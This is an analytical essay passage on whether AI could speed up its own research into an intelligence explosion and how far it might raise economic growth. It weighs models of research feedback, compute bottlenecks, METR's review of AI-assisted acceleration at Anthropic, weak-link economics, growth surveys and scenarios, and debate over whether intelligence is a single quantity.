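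An 18-fold rise over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. In Yudkowsky's halving series, this corresponds to *g* = 1.14, which lengthens the series from four years to about 4.7. Ideas can therefore get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured without stopping a speed explosion. This assumes that every doubling of chip capacity doubles the speed of the machine researchers and that no step involves a fixed delay.

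Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is a stronger objection to forecasts of power than to forecasts of speed, because the same program finishes sooner on a faster processor. Thorstad offers these points as reasons to demand better evidence for an intelligence explosion, and they are good reasons.

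If each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of the AI that does the research, the next doubling takes less time, and progress in AI software accelerates even with a fixed number of chips and people. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows. Tadepalli reports that Davidson and Houlden's work for Forethought gives a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. His own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates are just above the threshold of 1, but the true figure could easily be below it.

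Tadepalli adds a second condition, that the range of research tasks AI can do must grow quickly enough. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as weak links do in models of the whole economy. If it learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the same stock of chips has to cover more and more work. His central estimate for this condition is 3.45, above the required 1, although the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

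To get that estimate, he treats METR's time horizon as a limit on the length of task AI can do, and assumes a particular distribution of task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. If people did half of the research, their share would fall to 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two. Treating the horizon as a limit is a bold step, because the time a task takes people only roughly predicts whether AI will succeed at it, and AI may remain unable to do some short tasks that need good judgement.

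Both conditions hold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulated cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The model also provides little information about power superintelligence, because it treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply, and its list includes only tasks that people can do. It mainly tests whether a growing number of AI researchers could keep progress accelerating.

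### Computing power for experiments

The supply of chips limits how much fast machines can speed up AI research, even though its experiments run on computers. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If a laboratory has enough chips for ten such experiments a month, a thousand extra researchers can't increase that number, though they can help choose the experiments more carefully.

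Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a large increase in AI researchers could speed up progress even without more chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, labour can hardly replace computing power. They had limited data, especially on computing and wages, and their results don't show which model is right.

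The choice between the two models also affects Tadepalli's result, because his calculation covers only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing they need for experiments. If large experiments are essential, an intelligence explosion could fail even when both of his conditions hold.

A common reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments and that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. There is good evidence for the second claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A laboratory could now run hundreds of experiments of that size with the computing that one needed in 2019.

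The reply is weaker if the most useful experiments are always the largest ones. As models grow, the cost of a full-size experiment can stay the same or rise, even while the cost of running one at an earlier scale falls sharply. Some improvements may also work in small models but fail in large ones, and nobody would know without testing them in large models. Machines that could predict large-scale results from small tests would avoid much of this limit, but that would count as choosing experiments better, which speed alone might not make possible.

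### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use their models for research, so forecasters can compare these calculations with what has happened. The largest figures come from single tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a 52-fold speed-up on the task of making a piece of training code run faster. The figure measures the improvement in that code and can't serve as a research multiplier, because running the code is only one step in developing a model. The task is also unusually favourable, because a computer can time each new version and show at once whether it is faster. In September 2026 Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress.

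The same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution was large enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculated the strength of this loop by multiplying the strengths of its links.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 0.4 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the rate of further improvement by 1 percent. The loop then contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Algorithms also affect later discoveries directly, by providing something to build on and by using up the easy ideas. If this adds 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, and growth slows. If the second link had a strength of 1.5, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. (These values are only an example.)

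Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on the gains AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at the threshold. They call this a rough calculation and say the gain per point has been rising.

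On 5 November 2026, METR published new evidence in a review of Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

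METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's published estimates because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

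METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty. That would be about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, giving a research multiplier of roughly 1.7. The multiplier of 1.5 in *AI 2027* isn't directly comparable, because it covers only algorithms. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so other kinds of progress must have sped up by more than the total. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms normally improve threefold, the figures given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, algorithmic progress would have to run about three times faster to make combined progress 1.9 times faster. This rough figure assumes that scores on the index rise in step with the combined growth.

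Other causes could explain part of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. METR's comparison partly accounts for this, since its earlier period includes the first reasoning models. But METR warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

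Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other companies go faster. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

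In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The project-time model offers one way to reconcile this with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose 55 percent of a project's time had gone into work that AI now makes 12 times faster, and the other 45 percent into waiting for experiments and other steps that AI doesn't affect. The project would take half as long. Even if staff worked infinitely fast, it would go only about 2.2 times as fast as it did without AI.

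The staff are at least as likely to have overestimated. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers put their gain at a median of 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd doubts the gains were this large because software engineers in a METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

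A doubling of pace doesn't show that progress now sustains its own acceleration. If a new tool doubles everyone's productivity once, for example, research moves to a faster pace and stays there. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that it can begin to feed on itself before anyone notices an acceleration. Forecasters need to know whether each improvement in AI adds more to the pace than the growing difficulty of research takes away. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the review and had little confidence in this conclusion.

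The observed gains seem to come mostly from fast and plentiful help with work that people still direct. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These gains are some evidence for forecasts based on speed and number in a field where many tests are quick. They are much weaker evidence for forecasts based on power, or for similar gains in fields with slow experiments. For example, making a researcher's thinking 12 times faster would only shorten the project with 30-day tests from 3,400 days to 3,033.

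## Working out the effect on the economy

Making research ten times faster doesn't make an economy grow ten times faster. In a speech in November 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh cited estimates that research effort in the United States has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). Yet the economist Charles Jones shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, the aeroplane, the transistor and the internet arrived.

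Part of the reason is that ideas get harder to find. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Bloom and colleagues' data to estimate that productivity eventually rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power 0.32. A permanent tenfold increase in effort would then eventually make the economy about 2.1 times (10^0.32) as productive as it would be otherwise. If that took thirty years, it would add about 2.5 percentage points a year to growth over that period, and then the extra growth would fade.

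The other part is that new technology has to work alongside everything it leaves unchanged.

### The weak-links formula

Suppose a unit of output takes one hour of work, and a share *a* of that hour goes to tasks that machines then make *x* times more productive. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the same unit now takes *a*/*x* + 1 − *a* hours. Output per hour therefore changes by a factor of

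output gain = 1 / (*a*/*x* + 1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *x* = 10, the gain is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. The gain can't pass 2, however large *x* becomes, because the other half of the work still takes half an hour. With *a* = 0.9, the limit is 10. The formula works like the project-time model for research, with slow tasks in place of slow tests.

Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal turned brittle in the cold and leaked. His own profession, economics, is a more everyday example. A desktop computer today is nearly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which models to build and which hypotheses to test.

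Jones derives the same ceiling without assuming strictly fixed proportions. He sets the elasticity of substitution at one half, which means that when one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms increase their relative use of it by only about half a percent. He also holds the output of the hard tasks fixed. If the workers who lose their old tasks could move into the hard ones, the ceiling at this elasticity would be 1/(1 − *a*)², which is 4 instead of 2 when *a* = 0.5. How easily office workers can become electricians therefore affects growth as well as unemployment.

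The gain has no ceiling when tasks can substitute for one another more easily. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the gain is *x* to the power *a*, which keeps rising with *x*.

| Output gain | *x* = 10 | *x* = 100 | *x* = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitution, *a* = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Poor substitution, *a* = 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Easier substitution, *a* = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
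| Easier substitution, *a* = 0.9 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | None |

At *x* = 1,000 and *a* = 0.5, the two assumptions give answers that differ 16-fold, so a forecaster who assumes very fast machines has to take a position on substitution. The evidence doesn't settle which position is right. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use an elasticity of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

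These figures are gains in the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how long the change takes. A 1.82-fold gain adds about 6 percent a year if it takes ten years and 2 percent a year if it takes thirty. Explosive growth needs a much larger gain. An economy that grows by 25 percent a year for ten years ends up 9.3 times as large. With poor substitution, machines alone could produce that only if *a* were above 0.89, even if they did their share of the work instantly.

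Progress in the automated tasks also matters less as those tasks become more productive. After the gain of 1.82, they take up only 0.05 of the remaining 0.55 hours, or 9 percent, so doubling their productivity again would raise output by just under 5 percent.

### An example from software

Software is a good place to look for weak links. Jones says that AI has clearly begun to make software engineers more productive, but coding is only one of the tasks behind a finished program. A company that uses AI to write code three times as fast might, for example, release only 25 percent more programs.

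In the weak-links formula, an *x* of 3 and a gain of 1.25 mean that coding makes up 30 percent of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would raise releases by no more than 43 percent. With real data, this calculation would be only a rough guide, because more code isn't necessarily more useful.

There may also be a weak link outside the company, because faster coding gives users no extra time to try new programs. A thirtieth calendar app may be worth very little, so a forecaster who counted lines of code, or even releases, could overestimate the economic effect. But counting only sales could miss some of the benefit, since free software can be useful without adding much to measured output.

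### Faster machines or more tasks

Greater speed raises *x*, and so do more machines, if copies are cheap. A machine that drafts contracts ten times faster, or ten copies for the former price of one, makes each contract cheaper without changing which tasks machines can do. Greater power may also raise *a*, because a more capable machine may be able to do tasks that earlier ones could not.

Raising *a* becomes more valuable as machines get faster. When *a* = 0.5 and *x* = 10, making the machines ten times faster raises the gain by 9 percent, from 1.82 to 1.98. Moving another tenth of the work to machines instead, so that *a* = 0.6, raises the gain by 20 percent, to 2.17. At an earlier stage, when *a* = 0.5 and *x* = 2, doubling the speed raises output by 20 percent, while moving another tenth of the work to machines raises it by only 7 percent.

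A machine could remove the weak links without surpassing anyone's cognitive power, because people already do every task in today's economy. It would need a wide range of ordinary human skills, a body for the physical tasks, and permission. Power superintelligence alone wouldn't be enough, since a machine could prove theorems that no mathematician can prove and still be unable to clean a hotel room.

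Power would help less directly. A more powerful machine might design a cheap robot decades sooner than people would. It might also make a weak link unnecessary. For example, if nursing after hip fractures is slow and hard to automate, a drug that prevented the fractures would remove much of that work without automating the nursing. It might also invent products so valuable that people spent their money on them instead of on whatever remained scarce. The simple formula leaves out this last effect because its list of products is fixed.

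Some weak links could survive any increase in speed or power. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. In these cases, customers may want a person even if a machine could do the job better.

### Workers that an economy can build

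The argument for explosive growth requires machines that can replace workers and that other machines can produce. These machines don't have to think faster or better than people. A company can save up for a second factory, but saving can't quickly double the number of people available to work in it. Twice the factories with the same number of workers produce less than twice the output. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, investment can double both the factories and the labor, and output doubles too. The larger output then pays for still more machines.

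Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 30 percent in a year, and give three routes to it. The first combines new ideas with a growing stock of machines. Some of the extra output goes into research, and since everyone can use an idea at once, doubling all the inputs can more than double output. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if 0.32 + *β* is above 1, where 0.32 is estimated from Bloom and colleagues' data and *β* is how strongly output responds to the stock of machines. This means a 1 percent increase in machines has to raise output by more than 0.68 percent. If it does, growth can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find at the measured rate, as it could in Yudkowsky's halving series.

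The second route works even if nobody has a new idea. Growth passes 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI as efficient as the brain needs 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, that costs about $15,000, and the condition then requires an *s* of at least 0.2, a normal saving rate for a rich country.

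The result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power, which Bostrom put at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. At the low end, an AI worker would cost $1,500 and a saving rate of 4 percent would be enough, while at the high end it would cost $1.5 million and no saving rate would be enough. Cheaper chips and better software help to meet the condition, but a system can need little computing for some tasks and still be unable to replace a worker, as today's models show.

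The third route is a burst of automation. If machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, output jumps, and annual growth may be explosive for a short time even if it later returns to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for human-made goods. None seemed decisive to them, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against high confidence in that estimate because it relies on using economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

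Trammell and Korinek reach a similar result from a simpler starting point. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* the number of workers, and *A* and *B* the output of each. *A* is in effect the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 1, the economy reinvests 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, the economy grows by 25 percent a year (0.3 × 1 − 0.05). If a machine takes three years to produce its own cost, growth is only 5 percent. If research keeps raising *A*, growth accelerates.

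Their review finds that automating production robustly raises growth in this way, while automating research may not do so on its own. This would surprise anyone who expects superintelligence to affect the economy mainly through discovery. An economy with many competent, reproducible workers would grow very fast even without discoveries, but one with superhuman researchers and human builders might not. Hanson's economy of copied minds, which doubles every month, is an extreme example of the first kind.

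Land and minerals would slow such growth, since nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land earns 5 percent of income and machines earn the rest. The economy's steady growth rate is then 20 times the rate of technological progress (1/0.05), compared with about 1.5 times when machines and other capital earn a third of income. With technological progress of 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. They accept that a resource with no good substitute would eventually stop growth, but think the limit is distant because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight.

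An economy can have both weak links and reproducible workers. The ceiling of 1/(1 − *a*) holds for a given *a*, and rises as machines take over more tasks. If the share of work left to people shrank by 20 percent a year, the ceiling would rise by 25 percent a year. If people did half the work at the start, they would do about 5 percent of it after ten years. The disagreement over explosive growth is largely about whether automation could go that fast, and whether it would stop before the last few tasks.

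### Why growth may stay below ten percent

Jones thinks it probably won't go that fast. He describes two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years and expects reality to fall somewhere between them. In one, AI automates AI research and then almost everything else, and in some models growth could exceed 10 percent a year. In the other, AI is the latest in a line of important technologies that have kept growth at 2 percent.

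AI can still be important in this second scenario. Jones points out that each technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, so growth might have fallen without electricity and, later, computers. AI may be the next technology to keep it from falling. Moore's law has roughly held for sixty years with no lasting increase in American growth.

Jones also expects delays, as there were with electric motors. Factories gained a great deal from them only after spreading small motors around the building and reorganising production, which took decades. Swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor had gained them little. He concludes that AI could eventually raise growth above 5 percent by automating nearly all the weak links. The message in the title of Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) comes from his article.

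Weak links hold back an economy's growth more than they protect it from harm. Jones points out that when every link matters, breaking one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do little to raise the output of hospitals and farms, but someone could use it to attack the financial system they both depend on.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in rich countries within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which they say would still be massive. An economy growing at 4.5 percent doubles in about 16 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. Moll and Imas expect AI to raise growth with long and variable lags, and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

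The growth forecasts that Moll and Imas oppose differ widely. They quote Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 percent a year, the figure of 30 percent or more in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and advice from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They treat Douglas's phrase as meaning growth of 100 percent a year, which may be uncharitable, because the words they quote don't include a doubling time. Two doublings in a decade would take growth of about 15 percent a year.

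In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement to the weight economists put on weak links. His example is a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. A common reply to the weak-links argument is that models calibrated on past automation miss what is new about AI. Looms and tractors each replaced people at a few tasks, and inventors had to start again for the next task. A system that can learn most jobs from examples could in principle take over many at once. If so, the historical rate at which *a* has risen is a poor guide to the future rate. But the historical rate includes the time firms needed to reorganise, and firms won't necessarily reorganise faster because an AI learns quickly.

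Epoch AI tested stricter bottlenecks in GATE, its own economic model. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that even much tighter limits on substitution usually failed to prevent a huge acceleration within the first five simulated years. This counts against the idea that weak links rule out explosive growth, since a low ceiling on today's automation matters little if automation spreads fast enough. But Epoch AI also calls the model's default results, which include 23 percent growth in 2027, far too aggressive to be plausible. The model can still show that bottlenecks alone don't always prevent explosive growth, but it isn't much use for predicting when that growth will happen.

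The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* regards such models as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It also points out that if world output keeps growing at its historical average of 3.5 percent a year, it will be about 31 times larger in a century, which would already be a transformation.

The replies give good reasons not to treat Jones's ceiling as permanent. The case for delay seems stronger, at least for the next ten years, because it doesn't depend on any claim about what machines can never do. For example, a hospital that got a perfect AI doctor tomorrow would still have to change its building, its contracts and its rules about who may prescribe.

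### Surveys and scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast growth under three levels of AI capability in 2030, so as to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, 401 of the 560 participants came from the general public. The rest were 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy.

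- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

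A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how quickly anyone would adopt it.

On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent probability. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected growth of only 2.5 percent a year, compared with official medium-run forecasts of about 2 percent. Under the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth to rise to around 4 percent, and the economists alone expected 3.5 percent by 2050. They were much less certain about this scenario than about the others. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

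The survey therefore shows that many economists can assume dramatic progress in AI and still not expect dramatic economic growth. It doesn't show what they would expect from power superintelligence. The rapid scenario describes machines that work much faster than people and can do nearly everything people do, but the examples of their work are close in quality to the best human work, such as a book good enough to have won a Pulitzer Prize in 2025. The respondents may also have relied too much on past growth, since machines have never been able to replace nearly all workers.

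Models that assume such machines give much higher figures. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. RAND, an American research organisation, found a smaller effect when it compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Growth was higher in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The higher average suggests that growth was very fast in a minority of simulations.

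Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, and Jones joined Anthropic in June 2026 while on leave from Stanford. The scenarios run to 2030 and have no probabilities attached.

| Scenario for 2030 | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers' share of all income falls to 45 percent, from 60 percent today, and almost a fifth of people in cognitive occupations are out of work. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Weak links would lead to this difference in wages, because the tasks that machines can't do become scarcer relative to everything else.

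Growth of 15 percent is consistent with the weak-links argument, since the model assumes weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5. In the simple formula, a 32 percent gain requires only about a quarter of all work to become almost free. If that happens within a few years, growth will be very high for a while. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and stops at 2030, so it can't show whether the growth would last.

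In all three scenarios, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research and new ideas take time to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. Over a period as short as four years, though, most of the economic effect should still come from machines doing existing work.

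Warsh put more weight on research in his November speech. According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy*, he said that AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could "supercharge idea generation". Electricity, for example, led to decades of further inventions but didn't automate inventing. If AI did speed up idea generation, he said, growth could stay well above its long-run average, but he gave no figure.

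Federal Reserve staff have drawn up three illustrative scenarios, which EconoTimes summarises. In one, growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth rises but automation pushes up unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows, then recovers without the productivity gains. Warsh acknowledged that American productivity has not yet shown a lasting upward shift.

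Warsh talked of "super intelligence" in his speech, but AP explains that the Federal Reserve uses the term for AI in general because an executive order by President Trump requires federal agencies to do so. He was discussing the technology that companies are now adopting, not making a forecast about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Some of the people in this debate have bet on the outcome. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak in one year by the end of 2033, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Because the rise is measured from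 the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

At these odds, MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent. It may need a higher chance to find the bet worthwhile, since the winnings would matter less in a much richer world. A win also wouldn't prove that explosive growth had begun, because a sudden wave of automation could produce one year of 15 percent growth before the remaining weak links slowed growth again.

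## Checking whether the two categories are sound

An official statistic will settle MacAskill's bet on growth, but none could settle a bet on cognitive power because there is no agreed way to measure it. Some critics doubt that cognitive power is a single thing, and others doubt that having a lot of it would give a machine much control. If they are right, a forecaster could calculate everything correctly from a premise that has no definite meaning.

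### Whether power is a single quantity

A problem that is hard for one kind of mind can be easy for another, which complicates judging cognitive power by the hardest problems a system can solve. Most people find it nearly impossible to multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, a trivial task for a computer. Many robots still have difficulty finding the matching sock in a laundry basket, which a child can do easily.

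In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking all minds on one scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Any overall score depends on how the many goals and environments are weighted, and they see no neutral way to choose the weights. For example, if one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in negotiation, and another scores 60 in both, the first has the higher average with equal weights (65 to 60) but the lower one if negotiation counts double (about 57 to 60).

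Claims about growth have the same difficulty. Plotting intelligence over time requires a scale of intelligence, and so does Chalmers's example in which each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. They think this is much more likely than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Since a strange intelligence could still solve problems in one field that people never could, their argument doesn't rule out forecasts about a single field, but it does weaken the inference from ability in one field to general power.

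Speed superintelligence has a similar problem. Its definition fits a brain emulation better than it fits the systems companies now build, which can't do everything a person can. If a machine does nine tenths of a job a thousand times faster than a person but can't do the rest, it has no speed-up factor for the whole job.

On the other side, there is good evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain why. Researchers look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They find the one weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, and report the share it captures. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another,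 that share is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

Five unrelated tests would give 20 percent, and five perfectly correlated ones 100 percent.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explained 90 percent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The share in human tests is typically 40 to 60 percent. Part of his result is due to newer models doing better at everything, but after he removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77 percent of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)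 found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

At a correlation of 0.71, a model that scores two standard deviations above the trend on one test will, on average, score about 1.4 above it on another. A forecaster can reasonably use this to predict results on a similar test. It is much less useful for predicting performance on tasks unlike any in the set, such as calming a frightened patient.

The correlations also don't show why the abilities rise together. Krakauer points out that companies train their models on overlapping text and aim at the same known benchmarks. Rich hospitals tend to have both better surgeons and better scanners, but buying a scanner doesn't improve anyone's surgery. Likewise, a company that spends more on everything may get a model that is better at everything, even if skill at mathematics contributes nothing to skill at law.

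Forecasters who expect one skill to lead to others often have human learners in mind. People who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard subjects easily. They may have a few general methods of learning that work everywhere, or their brains may be faster and more reliable, and so make better use of the many particular skills that everyone inherits. If general methods explain the pattern, a machine that acquired them from mathematics could learn surgery or management quickly. If the particular skills matter more, engineers would have to develop the machine's ability in each field more or less separately, however good it was at mathematics. The benchmark correlations fit either explanation.

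Newer models may also be more specialised. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's general factor captured 92 percent of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, when systems that reason at length arrived. The later group contained just four models, so the fall may be due to chance. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most subjects stay close to a common direction of ability, and that mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly. If so, mathematics, where AI has made some of its most striking progress, is one of the least reliable guides to ability in other subjects.

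A forecaster makes this mistake by citing results in mathematics and programming, then describing machines that excel at medicine, diplomacy and running factories, without giving evidence from those fields or explaining how the skill would carry over. The same inference can fail even within one profession. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

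Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they take one absurd error as proof that a system is stupid. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

### Intelligence without influence

Even a machine that was powerful in every field might change very little. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point, and adds that Stalin would on this definition be the most intelligent person who ever lived. (His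 word "power" means influence in the sense used here.)

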